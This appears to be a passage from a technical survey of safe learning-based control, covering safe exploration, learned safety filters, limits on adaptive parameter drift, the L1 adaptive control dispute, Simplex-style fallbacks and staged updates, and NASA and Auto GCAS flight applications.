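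The learner then chooses a state in the region and an action that is certain to keep the plant there, picking the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. The current policy drives the plant to that state and serves as the fallback. After each measurement, the learner updates the model and the policy and computes a new region. If an update makes the region smaller, the learner can return to the previous policy.

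Berkenkamp and colleagues tested this method on a simulated inverted pendulum. Their initial model assumed too small a mass and ignored friction, so the first policy could recover only from small deviations. After 50 measurements, a neural-network policy performed much better and had a larger estimated safe region, which lay inside the true one, and the pendulum never fell. The method doesn't need to update in real time, because every policy it produces is safe to run in its own region for as long as necessary. But the grid limits the method to plants with few state variables.

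### When the confidence bounds are wrong

These guarantees depend on the assumptions about the unknown function. In the tank example, the length scale was 1. If the peak changes twice as quickly with the gain, the right length scale is 0.5, the standard deviation at a gain of 1.5 is 0.159 instead of 0.094, and the bound is 1.12 instead of 0.99. The algorithm would then have approved a gain that it should have rejected, and a single measurement could not have revealed the mistake.

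Berkenkamp and colleagues' theorem requires a confidence factor of

$$\beta_n = B_g + 4\sigma_\varepsilon\sqrt{\gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)} ,$$

where $B_g$ limits how complicated the model error can be, $\sigma_\varepsilon$ describes the measurement noise, $\gamma_n$ measures how much $n$ measurements can reveal, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. Nobody can measure $B_g$ directly, and the formula gives conservative bounds. In the pendulum experiment, they therefore set $\beta = 2$, which gives high confidence for each state separately but not for all states together. With a bound of two standard deviations, 20 independent decisions exactly at the limit carry a 37 per cent chance of at least one violation.

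The noise assumption can also fail. Suppose the level sensor has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. Averaging 100 independent readings reduces the uncertainty to 0.005. If the sensor instead reads 0.05 too low every time, averaging leaves the whole error in place, and the model assigns very little uncertainty to a wrong value.

Krasowski and colleagues warn that probabilistic methods sometimes miss an unsafe action. An operator who can't accept that still needs a hard filter that uses a conservative model to back up the learned one.

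### Learning the disturbance bound in flight

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, add a check that can detect a wrong bound during operation. They divide the plant's behaviour into a known model and an unknown disturbance $d(s)$ that depends on the state. For a quadrotor flying vertically, the model predicts acceleration from thrust and gravity, and the difference from the measured acceleration gives a sample of $d$. A Gaussian process turns these samples into a bound for every state:

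$$\hat{\mathcal D}(s) = \big[\,\bar d(s) - z\,\sigma(s),\ \ \bar d(s) + z\,\sigma(s)\,\big],$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95 per cent confidence. A Hamilton–Jacobi computation then finds the largest safe set for disturbances within the bound.

A tighter bound on the disturbance gives the learner more room to explore. Suppose a quadrotor descends at 2 metres per second and its motors can slow it at 5 metres per second squared. With a disturbance of up to 1.5, it can rely on only 3.5, so it has to start braking 0.57 metres above the floor. If data reduce the bound to 0.5, it can wait until 0.44 metres to brake. But if the true disturbance is 1.5, braking that late will make it hit the floor.

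Recomputing the safe set takes seconds or minutes, so Fisac and colleagues also check the old bound against each new measurement. They calculate the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies inside the bound, given all the data so far. If this probability falls below a threshold, the fallback takes over, even if the plant is well inside the computed safe set. The fallback applies the safest available action instead of the closest permitted one. Suppose the original estimate of the disturbance was 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the bound runs from −0.98 to 0.98. If new measurements shift the estimate to 0.8 and the standard deviation stays the same, the probability falls from 95 to 64 per cent, which would trigger the fallback if the threshold were 80 per cent.

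Fisac and colleagues prove that the bound only has to be correct along one complete contour of the safety value between the plant and the failure set, because the fallback can hold the plant at that contour. A whole contour is difficult to check because the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at a time, so the experiments checked the bound only at the current state. This check can give a useful warning but doesn't guarantee safety in general.

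### Three flights

Fisac and colleagues tested the method on real quadrotors that had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres. In the first flight, they started the learner in mid-air with all its gains at zero. Its target height alternated between 1.5 and 0.1 metres. The filter assumed a disturbance of up to 1.5 metres per second squared and did not update this bound.

The quadrotor immediately fell. At the boundary of the safe set, the fallback applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. For some time, the fallback kept intervening and the learner regained control only briefly. Fisac and colleagues report that these interventions slowed learning, because the on-policy algorithm gained no information about its own commands while the fallback was flying. After about 40 seconds, the learner climbed towards its target and held control for longer. After 60 seconds,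 it followed the target approximately, and the fallback intervened only during steep descents.

In the second flight, the system updated the bound. After 10 seconds, it used the flight data to compute a new safe set, which took about 2 seconds. The new set was too large because it was based on too few measurements. The measured disturbances soon approached the edge of the new bound, and the fallback intervened several times to keep the quadrotor away from the floor. A third set, based on 20 seconds of data, was larger than the first and smaller than the second. After that, the confidence check did not trigger again. The quadrotor had left the initial conservative set but stayed within the final one throughout, even before the system computed it.

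The filter's safe set therefore included unsafe states for a while, but the confidence check kept the quadrotor from relying on it. A system that enlarges its safe set from data needs a similar way to bar states it had previously allowed.

In the third flight, the researchers switched on a fan after about 45 seconds. It stood on the floor and pointed slightly upwards, so its effect grew as the quadrotor descended. The filter assumed a disturbance of up to 2 metres per second squared. Without the confidence check, the quadrotor repeatedly struck the ground. When the check was on, it detected that the disturbance did not match the filter's assumption, and the quadrotor stayed out of the affected area for the rest of the flight.

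This is strong evidence that the check can work on a real machine, though under favourable conditions. The safety model had only two state variables, height and vertical speed, because a separate controller handled sideways motion. A motion-capture system measured the state, and a laptop did most of the computing. More recent hardware experiments, such as AutoSafe's on a cart and pole, focus on improving the policy rather than enlarging the safe set from data.

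### Sudden changes in the plant

The quadrotor could detect the fan's effect before reaching the most dangerous area. But if the car drives onto ice 41 metres from an obstacle and its maximum deceleration drops to 3 metres per second squared, it needs 67 metres to stop. The first measurement on the ice would reveal the change, but by then no action could prevent a collision. Only a margin that the engineers included in advance can protect the car, and a filter that has learned from weeks of dry roads may have removed that margin.

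Some methods are also slow to adjust when old data no longer apply. A Gaussian process with fixed settings becomes less uncertain wherever it gets a new measurement, whatever the value, so a surprising result shifts the mean without widening the uncertainty. Refitting the settings can correct this, but Fisac and colleagues did so only when they computed a new bound. For slow changes, they suggest adding time as an input to the Gaussian process so that old measurements count for less.

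Berkenkamp and colleagues' exploration proof keeps only the values that every confidence interval so far has allowed, so that an action classified as safe is never reclassified as unsafe. This makes sense if the plant never changes. But suppose the data first place a gain's peak between 0.80 and 0.90, then between 0.98 and 1.12 after the pump changes. No value lies in both intervals, so the proof no longer applies. An online learner has to be able to shrink its safe set as well as enlarge it.

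### Learning the filter and the model together

Oh and colleagues observe that Gaussian processes scale poorly to large problems, and that safe model-based methods generally need a rough model and an initial safe set with a backup controller. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, try to remove these requirements. Their algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, starts with a definition of failure and a set of recorded data, and learns a model, a filter and a policy.

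The model is an ensemble of seven neural networks that each predict the next state. Their predictions agree where they had enough training data and tend to disagree elsewhere. The algorithm marks the states and actions where they disagree as uncertain. It then trains the filter inside the model, where failures do no damage. The filter earns 1 point for every step on which the simulated plant is both safe and within the certain region. If the plant becomes unsafe or leaves the certain region, the filter loses 100 points and the run ends, so an action with an unknown result is penalized as heavily as a failure.

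In each state, the filter draws a straight boundary through the space of actions and permits those on one side, $w^{\top} a \ge b$. It doesn't learn $w$ and $b$ directly, but a single vector $u$ with a length between 0 and 1, from which it computes

$$w = \frac{u}{\lVert u \rVert_2}, \qquad b = \big(2\lVert u \rVert_2 - 1\big)\,\lVert w \rVert_1 .$$

The direction of $u$ determines which side is safe, and its length determines how much the filter forbids. If the action is a single force between −1 and 1, the filter permits only forces of at least 0.5 when $u = 0.75$, and only forces of at least −0.5 when $u = 0.25$. A small penalty on the length helps keep the filter from forbidding more than necessary. A version of the filter that learned $w$ and $b$ separately did not become reliable.

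The policy then trains with this filter in place, both in the model and on the plant. Its training data record the actions it proposed, with a penalty for the size of each correction, while the model learns from the actions that were executed. After 40,000 steps on the plant, the cycle starts again. The new data enlarge the region where the model is certain, so the next filter can permit more actions.

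Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR in two simulations with ten random seeds each. In the first, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a position near the end of its track. In the second, a two-legged walker with 17 state variables and 6 actions had to keep its torso within a certain range of heights and angles. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than any other method tested, and at most one per seed on the cart. Among the safe methods, it performed best on the cart and about as well as the leading alternative on the walker. A similar learner without safety measures earned more reward on both tasks.

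On the cart, the region where the model was certain grew far beyond the initial data, and performance improved as it grew. On the walker, performance was good from the start but then stagnated. Eisele and colleagues conclude that expanding the region efficiently is still a problem for plants with many variables.

In tests on the cart, every state and action checked in the region where the model was considered certain had a one-step prediction error below 0.01, but the checks covered only two slices of the state space. Networks that learned from the same data can also make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. The algorithm could not easily keep pace with a changing plant because it retrains the filter from scratch in every cycle. One training run took about 40 minutes for the cart and 7 hours for the walker on a powerful graphics processor.

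### The data that come before the filter

Dyna-SAuR's failure counts exclude the initial data collection, which Eisele and colleagues ran without safety constraints for 30,000 steps on the cart and 4,000,000 on the walker. The counts for the other safe methods exclude a warm-up of the same length, so the comparison is fair, but an operator starting on a new machine would also have to deal with any failures during this phase. At 100 steps per second, 4,000,000 steps would take about 11 hours.

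Eisele and colleagues acknowledge that safety without any prior knowledge is an ill-defined problem. Someone has to provide a model, a trusted controller or records of earlier operation. If those records include failures, those failures have already happened on the plant. In these experiments, the initial data came from controllers that could already balance the cart's pole or keep the walker upright to some extent.

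According to the paper, logs from any existing controller could replace this data. But logs from a plant in steady operation usually contain little variation, whereas half the actions in the paper's data were random. The walker needed so many steps because the model had to be accurate for a wide range of actions in each state. With ordinary logs, the networks' predictions would agree only for the few actions that the old controller used. The first filter would then permit little else, and the operator would have to widen the range of permitted actions through planned tests, under a fallback that doesn't depend on the learned model.

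## Limiting and testing changes to the learner itself

A learner can get much worse without doing anything its filter forbids. Suppose a pump can fill or drain the tank at up to 0.20 per second, and the target level is 0.6. Once a second, the controller measures the deviation and commands a rate of $-g$ times the deviation. With a gain $g$ of 0.5, the deviation halves every second. If an update raises the gain to 2.1, each correction overshoots and leaves a deviation 10 per cent larger on the other side of the target. The deviation grows until the pump reaches its maximum rate. The level then swings between about 0.5 and 0.7, and the pump reverses every second. The barrier filter never intervenes, because at a level of 0.5 it permits a rate of 0.25.

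Around a target of 0.9, the same gain would trigger the filter repeatedly. An update that cut the gain to zero would leave the level wherever it happened to be. The tank would not overflow in any of these cases, but the operator would have been better off with the old parameters. *Physical AI* (2026) treats stability, which concerns how the plant's motion develops, as a separate question from safety, which concerns whether the plant enters forbidden states. Engineers therefore also limit how the learner's parameters can change, and test a changed learner before it controls the plant.

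### How an adaptive gain drifts

Adaptive control has the oldest tools for this, and a plant with one state variable shows why it needs them. Karafyllis and Krstic (2024), in *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control*, use the plant, controller and update law

$$\dot y = \theta y + u + d, \qquad u = -cy - \hat\theta y - q y^3, \qquad \dot{\hat\theta} = \Gamma y^2 .$$

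Here $y$ is the deviation from the target, $u$ the action and $d$ a disturbance. The plant's growth rate $\theta$ is 3, but the controller isn't given this value and uses an estimate $\hat\theta$. The update law increases the estimate whenever $y$ differs from zero, and can never reduce it.

Without a disturbance, the deviation dies out and the estimate stops growing, though not necessarily at 3. With a disturbance that swings between −2 and 2 every two seconds, the deviation never dies out, so the estimate grows for as long as the controller runs. By a rough calculation, with the values in the paper's simulation ($c = 1$, $\Gamma = 10$), the estimate reaches about 60 after an hour. A digital controller that acts every 0.05 seconds would become unstable on this plant after roughly a quarter of an hour, when $c + \hat\theta$ exceeds about 40. After that, the growing error makes the estimate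 rise faster.

*Physical AI* also lists unmodelled dynamics and sensor bias as causes of drift. Sensor bias is especially troublesome because the learner keeps correcting an error that doesn't exist.

### Projection onto a bounded set

The most direct remedy is to keep the parameters inside a fixed region. Lavretsky, Gibson and Annaswamy (2011), in *Projection Operator in Adaptive Systems*, analyse the usual way of doing this. The designer chooses an inner radius $R$ and a margin $\varepsilon$, and defines

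$$f(\theta) = \frac{\lVert\theta\rVert^2 - R^2}{2\varepsilon R + \varepsilon^2},$$

which is 0 on the inner circle and 1 on the outer one. If the ordinary law asks the parameters to change at the rate $\nu$, the projected law uses

$$\dot\theta = \nu - f(\theta)\,\frac{\nabla f\,\nabla f^{\top}}{\lVert \nabla f\rVert^2}\,\nu$$

when the parameters are outside the inner circle and $\nu$ points outwards. Otherwise, it uses $\nu$ unchanged.

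Suppose a controller has two gains, currently $(1.5, 0.5)$, and the designer has set $R = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$. The squared length of the gain vector is 2.5, so $f = (2.5 - 1)/3 = 0.5$. The ordinary law asks for a change of $(1, 1)$. This consists of an outward part, $(1.2, 0.4)$, and a sideways part, $(-0.2, 0.6)$. The projection removes half of the outward part and leaves the sideways part alone, so the gains change at the rate

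$$(0.6,\ 0.2) + (-0.2,\ 0.6) = (0.4,\ 0.8).$$

On the outer circle, where $f = 1$, it would remove the whole outward part, so the gains could only move along the circle or back inside.

Lavretsky and colleagues prove that parameters which start inside the outer circle never leave it, and that the correction never pushes them away from their correct values if those values lie within the inner circle. The usual stability proof therefore still works with the projection. Both results assume continuous updates, but a digital controller updates in steps. A sideways step of 0.1 from $(2, 0)$ ends at $(2, 0.1)$, slightly outside the circle, so the controller also needs a clamp that scales the result back.

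Choosing the radius is harder. A circle that is too small excludes gains the plant needs, and one that is too large includes gains that make the loop unstable. *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017) reports that projection prevented drift in experiments, but that no well-defined procedure exists for setting the bound. It suggests running several experiments without projection and observing how far the parameters move. That is reasonable on a test stand, but a plant in service would have to run with an unrestricted learner while the bound was being determined.

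### Dead zones, leakage and rate limits

A dead zone stops learning when the error is small enough to be noise. *Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2019) gives a version for nonlinear plants and proves that the error converges to the dead zone. Applied to the tracking-error law of adaptive control, the rule is

$$\Theta_{k+1} = \begin{cases} \Theta_k - \Gamma\,\omega_k B^{\top} P e_k & \text{if } \lVert e_k\rVert > \Phi, \\ \Theta_k & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

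On the drifting plant, a threshold $\Phi$ of 0.2 would make the estimate level off at around 11.5, because a gain of that size keeps the disturbance from moving the plant by more than 0.2. A threshold of 0.1 would let the estimate rise to about 22. The designer trades accuracy against drift and needs to know how large an error the disturbance can cause, because learning never stops if the threshold is too low.

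Leakage, which control engineers call σ-modification, works without such a threshold. It continually pulls the estimate back towards zero:

$$\dot{\hat\theta} = \Gamma y^2 - \sigma\hat\theta .$$

Karafyllis and Krstic prove that the plant and the estimate then stay bounded under any bounded disturbance. But the controller forgets what it has learned when the plant is quiet. With $\sigma = q = 0.5$ and no disturbance, their formula gives a resting deviation of 0.31 instead of 0. The estimate settles at about 1.95, just below the value of 2 that would hold the plant on target, because the remaining error drives just enough learning to offset the leakage. Reducing $\sigma$ to 0.05 shrinks the deviation to 0.10. The designer can't calculate the deviation in advance, though, because it depends on the unknown $\theta$.

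If engineers trust the starting parameters, they can make the estimate leak towards those instead of towards zero. Karafyllis and Krstic prefer to combine a dead zone with an update that slows down as the gain grows.

A rate limit caps the change per tick, $\lVert\theta_{k+1} - \theta_k\rVert \le r$. This gives a monitor time to detect drift, though it does not prevent it. In the tank example, if the gain starts at 0.5 and rises at a maximum rate of 0.01 per second, it passes 1 after 50 seconds, and the level begins to overshoot its target. After 150 seconds the gain reaches 2, where the swings no longer die out. A monitor that counts pump reversals therefore has 100 seconds to freeze the learner. The same limit would have been harmful on the simulated joint whose damping suddenly fell from 10 to 0.1, because that joint kept following its commands only by changing its gains quickly.

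All these tools suit controllers with a few gains whose effects engineers understand. For neural networks, the proofs are much weaker. According to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), many designs adapt only the outer layer's weights and leave the rest fixed to keep the stability proof manageable. Very few results cover networks whose hidden layers also change. Engineers also learn little about the resulting actions from a bound on a million weights, since a tiny change in some weights may matter more than a large change in others. Limiting the change in behaviour is often more useful. TRPO, one of the algorithms in the pendulum experiment, does this by restricting how much each update can alter the probabilities of the policy's actions.

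### L1 adaptive control and its critics

A high adaptation gain lets a controller respond quickly to a change in the plant, but it also turns noise into rapid variation in the controller's gains, which reaches the actuators. L1 adaptive control keeps the fast estimation but puts a low-pass filter between the estimate and the plant, which passes slow variations and weakens fast ones. In *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues (2011) promise "guaranteed robustness with fast adaptation". In lecture slides, Hovakimyan blames the 1967 crash of the X-15A-3, a rocket-powered research aircraft, on an adaptive controller that was stable but not robust.

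An ordinary adaptive controller would apply $u = \hat\theta^{\top}x$, where $x$ is the plant's state. The L1 version in its simplest form applies

$$\dot u = -k\,(u - \hat\theta^{\top} x),$$

so the action follows the estimate with a delay that depends on $k$. With $k = 10$, an oscillation of 1 radian per second passes almost unchanged, while one of 100 radians per second shrinks to a tenth of its size. The estimate comes from a predictor, which simulates the plant with the current parameters. The update law uses the difference between the predicted and measured states instead of the tracking error.

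In the University of Illinois' *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control*, the method's proponents claim that this decouples estimation from control, so estimation can be arbitrarily fast while the controller still tolerates some delay in the loop.

Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control*, argue that the filter makes the estimation pointless. The argument is short for a plant with one state variable,

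$$\dot x = -a x + u - \theta x,$$

where $a$ is the decay rate that the designer wants and $\theta$ is unknown. Rearranging gives $u - \theta x = \dot x + a x$. If the estimate were correct, the L1 law would therefore be $\dot u = -k(\dot x + a x)$, and integrating both sides gives, up to a constant,

$$u = -k x - k a \int x\, dt .$$

The unknown $\theta$ has disappeared, leaving a PI controller, the standard industrial type, which responds to the current error and to its accumulated total. An incorrect estimate adds an extra term to this controller, and Ortega and Panteley prove that the term shrinks to zero if the plant's signals stay bounded. In that case, the L1 controller converges to a fixed controller that engineers could have built without estimating anything. They also prove that if the fixed controller fails to stabilise the plant, the L1 controller fails too.

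Their proof covers linear plants with one input, constant parameters and a fully measured state. *When is a Parameterized Controller Suitable for Adaptive Control?* (2014) extends the result to standard model-reference controllers with a filter at the plant's input. In *L1-Adaptive Control* (2014), Ioannou, Annaswamy and colleagues go further and conclude that the filter makes performance and robustness worse.

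The proponents reject these criticisms. In a published notice, the University of Illinois group calls the theoretical claims "plainly wrong". In the Q&A, they accept that one can derive a simple L1 controller from a PI controller by integrating the prediction error and adding the filter. But they say these changes let the integrator run as fast as the processor allows, so the controller can compensate for rapid changes that an ordinary PI controller cannot. *Voltage Control of DC Islanded Microgrids* (2018) also defends the method, arguing that one critical paper misunderstood where the filter goes, but concedes that very high adaptation gains can make the controller's equations so stiff that numerical solvers fail.

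Ortega and Panteley's derivation is convincing for a plant with constant parameters. The proponents' best answer is about how the controller behaves before the estimate converges or while the plant keeps changing. Flight tests alone don't settle that point. The Q&A cites a small NASA test aircraft that an L1 controller kept under control beyond the stall, but Ortega and Panteley reply that such successes are unsurprising because PI controllers are robust. Showing what the estimation adds would require testing a well-tuned PI controller on the same aircraft and comparing the results.

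The filter also offers little protection against a slow error. It reduces the effect of a gain that jumps from one tick to the next, but passes on almost all the effect of one that drifts upwards over an hour. L1 controllers therefore also use parameter projection, which keeps each estimate within set bounds. Ortega and Panteley object that, at very high adaptation gains, the projected estimate jumps back and forth between its bounds. They favour the older approach of a small adaptation gain, which makes the parameters change slowly compared with the plant.

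### Retraining the learner while the fallback drives

*Neural Simplex Architecture* deals with a different kind of learner, a neural network that has already made a mistake. Its adaptation module updates the network only while the fallback is driving:

$$\theta_t = \begin{cases} \mathrm{RL}\big(\theta_{t-1},\, (s_t, a^L_t, s', r')\big) & \text{if the fallback is driving,} \\ \theta_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

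RL stands for one update of the learning algorithm, here DDPG. Each update uses a record from shadow mode, which contains the learner's proposal $a^L_t$, the next state $s'$ from the one-step simulation and the reward $r'$, which is a large penalty if the proposal is unrecoverable. The network's parameters never change while it controls the plant, so a bad update cannot occur in the middle of a manoeuvre.

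*Neural Simplex Architecture* compares several ways to collect the data. Retraining was more stable when it started with the replay buffer from the original training, so that new records replaced the old ones gradually. It also worked better when the module recorded the learner's proposals at every tick, even when the learner was in control, and added noise to them. The noise affects only the stored proposals and their simulated results, so the learner can explore without the plant ever executing a noisy action.

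The simulated rover's learner earned 10,000 points for reaching the target and lost 20,000 for an unrecoverable proposal. At every other step, it lost 1 point plus 20 points per metre of distance from the target. After 5 million steps of initial training, the rover made 10,000 runs in its sandbox, and the learner received one update for each of the roughly 71,000 ticks on which the fallback drove. To measure the effect of these updates, four versions of the learner were tested without the sandbox from the same 1,000 starting positions.

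| | Initial training | 20,000 updates | 50,000 updates | 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unrecoverable proposal | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Runs that reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
| Runs that ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Average return | −9,137 | −9,969 | −5,315 | −684 |

The 71,000 retraining updates clearly helped, and they helped more than continuing the original training for another 3 million steps, probably because they concentrated on situations that the rover met. But the improvement wasn't steady. After 20,000 updates, fewer runs contained an unrecoverable proposal than at the start and slightly more reached the target, yet the average return was lower and more runs timed out. An operator who deployed that version because it triggered the monitor less often would have got a controller that did worse on the rover's reward. The obstacles were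 also the same in training and testing, so the table is only weak evidence of how well the retrained rover would do elsewhere.

The second case study was a simulated insulin pump for type 1 diabetes. Blood glucose had to stay between 4 and 11 millimoles per litre, and the reward penalised dangerously low glucose more than twice as steeply as high glucose. The researchers stopped the initial training early, after 107,000 steps, to imitate a controller that doesn't suit its patient. In the sandbox, 250 of the first 400 runs led to a handover and retraining, but none of the remaining 9,600 did.

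They then tested the initial and retrained versions from 1,000 starting states. The initial version made an unrecoverable proposal in every run and the retrained version in none, while the average return rose from 824 to 2,402. From this, we can be 95 per cent confident that the retrained version's true failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent for starting states of this kind. The number of updates is unclear, because the paper lists 61 but the 250 runs with a handover should have produced at least 250.

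Both results depend on an accurate simulator. In these experiments the plant was a simulation, so the predicted outcome of each proposal could match what the plant would have done. A real patient may respond more strongly to insulin than the model assumes. Suppose glucose is 6.5 and the model predicts that a dose will lower it by 2, to a safe 4.5, but it actually falls by 3, to 3.5. The monitor would approve the dose, the retraining would reward it, and the simulation used to decide whether to return control would show no problem, because all three use the same model. *Neural Simplex Architecture* proposes to address such deviations in future work with techniques from L1Simplex, which combines L1 adaptive control with the Simplex architecture.

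Another limitation of the update rule is that it never retrains a learner that performs badly within the permitted range, because learning happens only after a handover. The tank controller that makes the level swing between 0.5 and 0.7 would continue indefinitely because the fallback never takes over. To correct it, the operator needs a performance trigger as well as a safety trigger.

### Releasing updates in stages

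A staged release separates training from control completely. A frozen snapshot of the learner drives the plant while a copy trains in the background. From time to time, engineers freeze the copy and test it, and if it passes, it replaces the snapshot. They keep the old snapshot so they can return to it.

Some of the systems in earlier sections already work partly this way. On AutoSafe's physical cart and pole, a workstation calculated the updates and periodically sent new parameters to the controller. Dyna-SAuR rebuilds its model and filter after every 40,000 steps on the plant. In Berkenkamp and colleagues' method, the learner can return to its previous policy if an update makes the safe region smaller. For its pendulum and insulin pump, *Neural Simplex Architecture* briefly simulates the retrained learner before giving it control. This tests the learner before promotion, but only from the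 plant's current state.

A fuller test would replay states from the plant's records, especially those where earlier versions failed, and simulate the candidate on plants with worn pumps, slow sensors and other plausible faults. It should measure performance and actuator movement as well as safety. The tank controller with a gain of 2.1 would have failed a check on pump reversals, and the rover's controller after 20,000 updates would have failed a check on average return.

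The number of test runs each update needs limits how often the operator can release one. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 contains an unrecoverable proposal, a candidate must complete about 3,000 runs without such a proposal. Frequent releases also give bad candidates more chances to pass. If each bad version has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 bad versions passes is 64 per cent. Reusing test cases makes this worse, because training may gradually fit the learner to them.

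Even a good test can miss something, so a new version should start with little authority. In the tank example, the trusted side could at first keep the new version's commanded rate within 0.02 of the old version's, then widen the range after a day without problems. The old version would keep running in shadow mode for comparison.

The operator also needs a rule for when to roll back. A rising number of filter interventions is an obvious sign of trouble, but errors in the learner's predictions can appear earlier. In *Towards Run-time Assurance of Advanced Propulsion Algorithms*, Wong, Schierman and colleagues simulate a jet engine whose controller relies on a self-tuning model. Their monitor compares the model's estimates with six engine quantities, such as shaft speeds and pressures, and switches to a conventional controller if any differs by more than 1 per cent. In several simulations,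 monitored values crossed their limits only briefly. Switching permanently after one crossing would be safe but perhaps too conservative, so a rollback rule should probably require the problem to persist for some time.

Restoring the old policy's parameters isn't enough if the critic and replay buffer still contain whatever caused the bad update, because training will produce the same mistake again. Rollback also doesn't restore the plant, so the fallback may have to bring it back to a state that the old version can handle. If the pump has worn since engineers tested that version, it may now perform worse than the one it replaces. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* describes a controller that keeps several models of the plant, selects the one with the smallest prediction error and then tunes it. An operator could similarly store snapshots for different conditions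 and return to the one that best fits the plant's recent behaviour, instead of the most recent one.

Staged releases delay improvements to the controller. If a pump loses 1 per cent of its output every hour and the operator releases an update once a day, the controller may fail to account for a loss of up to 24 per cent before the next release, even if testing takes no time. After a sudden change, the system could fail while waiting for an update. *Planning to Learn* (2026) reports experiments in which a Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone, started with an incorrect parameter estimate and learned a better one while stabilising itself in flight. A drone that had to wait a day for the better estimate might crash first. The method's safety calculations predict how much the parameter error will shrink and tighten the bounds on where the drone could go accordingly.

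A controller can use both speeds by adapting a few gains at every tick, with projection and a rate limit, and changing the neural network above them only through tested releases. The running robot with a frozen policy and an adaptive layer underneath had this structure and recovered from a change that the frozen policy could not handle alone. Engineers have to test the two layers together, because gains that have adapted to one version of the network may be wrong for the next. Resetting the gains at each release avoids this problem but discards what the controller has learned about the plant's current condition.

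## Use and certification in aircraft, cooling plants and insulin delivery

Engineers have put monitors, fallbacks and authority limits into working machines in several industries, but seldom around a controller that keeps learning while it runs. NASA flew such a controller on a research aircraft. Google's cooling systems improve mainly by retraining on stored data. The clearest example on sale is the iLet, an insulin pump that keeps adjusting its doses to the wearer.

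### A neural network in the flight controls

In 2006, NASA let a neural network learn in real time aboard an NF-15B, a modified fighter with canards, small wings ahead of the main ones. The aim was to keep an aircraft controllable after damage or an unforeseen failure.

The controller compared the aircraft's response with a reference model and used dynamic inversion, which works backwards from a wanted acceleration to the surface movements that should produce it. That calculation relies on a stored model of the aircraft, and damage makes the stored model wrong. The network therefore added corrections to the wanted roll, pitch and yaw accelerations. Each correction was a weighted sum of signals from the aircraft, and the weights changed according to

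$$\dot w = -G\,\big(e\,\beta + L\,|e|\,w\big).$$

Here $w$ contains the weights, $\beta$ the signals they multiply, $e$ the tracking error and $G$ the adaptation gain. The term with $L$ is a form of leakage that acts only while there is an error, so the network keeps its learned weights while the aircraft is tracking well. It also bounds the weights. If no signal in $\beta$ exceeds 1 and $L = 0.5$, a weight that reaches 2 cannot grow further, because the leakage then cancels the largest increase the error can cause. A larger $G$ brings the weights to that bound sooner but doesn't change the bound.

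In addition to this bound, NASA kept the network and its safeguards on separate processors. The network ran on a research processor that had no backup. The experimental control laws, limits and safety monitors ran on redundant processors in the flight computers, so a fault in the network's processor could not disable the limits or monitors.

The main check on the network's output was a floating limiter, a window of permitted values that could move only slowly. If a correction fell outside the window, the limiter held it at the edge, moved the window towards the requested value at a fixed rate and started a counter. If the correction stayed outside the window too long, the system disconnected the network and returned to conventional control. Suppose the window extends 2 units either side of zero and can move by 1 unit per second. If the network's correction jumps from 0 to 10, the aircraft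 receives 2 units at first and 5 units after three seconds, unless the system has already disconnected the network.

This limiter doesn't need an estimate of the recoverable region, which would be very hard to calculate for an aircraft with unknown damage. But it checks only the size, speed and persistence of a correction. Unlike a Simplex monitor, it doesn't test whether the aircraft could still recover afterwards.

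NASA simulated two failures in flight. The first abruptly made the aircraft less stable. With adaptation on, the stability margins improved and the aircraft followed its reference model more closely, but the weights kept changing with further manoeuvres instead of settling. The second failure froze one stabilator, a movable tail surface. Adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but the pilots tended to get into oscillations in roll because their corrections fell out of step with the aircraft's response.

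This second result shows a difficulty that analyzing a single controller misses. The pilot was also learning to handle the damaged aircraft while the network was changing how it responded.

Burken, Hanson and colleagues describe, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, a controller redesigned to reduce the oscillations and be more robust. NASA tested it on the same type of aircraft. For control surface failures, it performed better than both the earlier adaptive controller and a baseline without adaptation. This is evidence that learning in flight can help, though the learner's design mattered a great deal.

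Software created the failures in the tests, so the crew could end a test by restoring a healthy aircraft. That would not be possible after real damage, when switching off the learner would return the pilot to a conventional controller designed for an intact aircraft.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the best-known run-time override in military aviation, does not learn. It entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014 and overrides a pilot who is about to fly into the ground, perhaps because the pilot is distracted or has lost consciousness in a hard turn.

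The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at about 5 g. It compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the predicted recovery would only just clear the ground, the autopilot carries it out and then gives control back. This is the same test as in Simplex, with a fixed escape manoeuvre as the fallback.

A rough calculation shows how late an aircraft can start recovering from a dive. Suppose it dives at 30 degrees at 250 metres per second and takes one second to roll upright. It loses 125 metres during the roll. It then pulls up at 5 g, following an arc with a radius of about 1,550 metres, and loses another 210 metres. The recovery therefore has to start about 335 metres above the ground, plus a margin for errors in the map and the aircraft's position.

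Combat pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that interrupted them. The designers of Auto GCAS therefore put avoiding harm first, avoiding interference with the pilot second and preventing collisions third. Because of this ranking, the system waits a long time before it intervenes and does not prevent every possible collision.

Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016, a student pilot fainted during a turn at more than 8 g, and the system recovered the aircraft from the dive that followed. Such cases are strong evidence that a simple, verified override can take control from an unreliable operator and return it safely.

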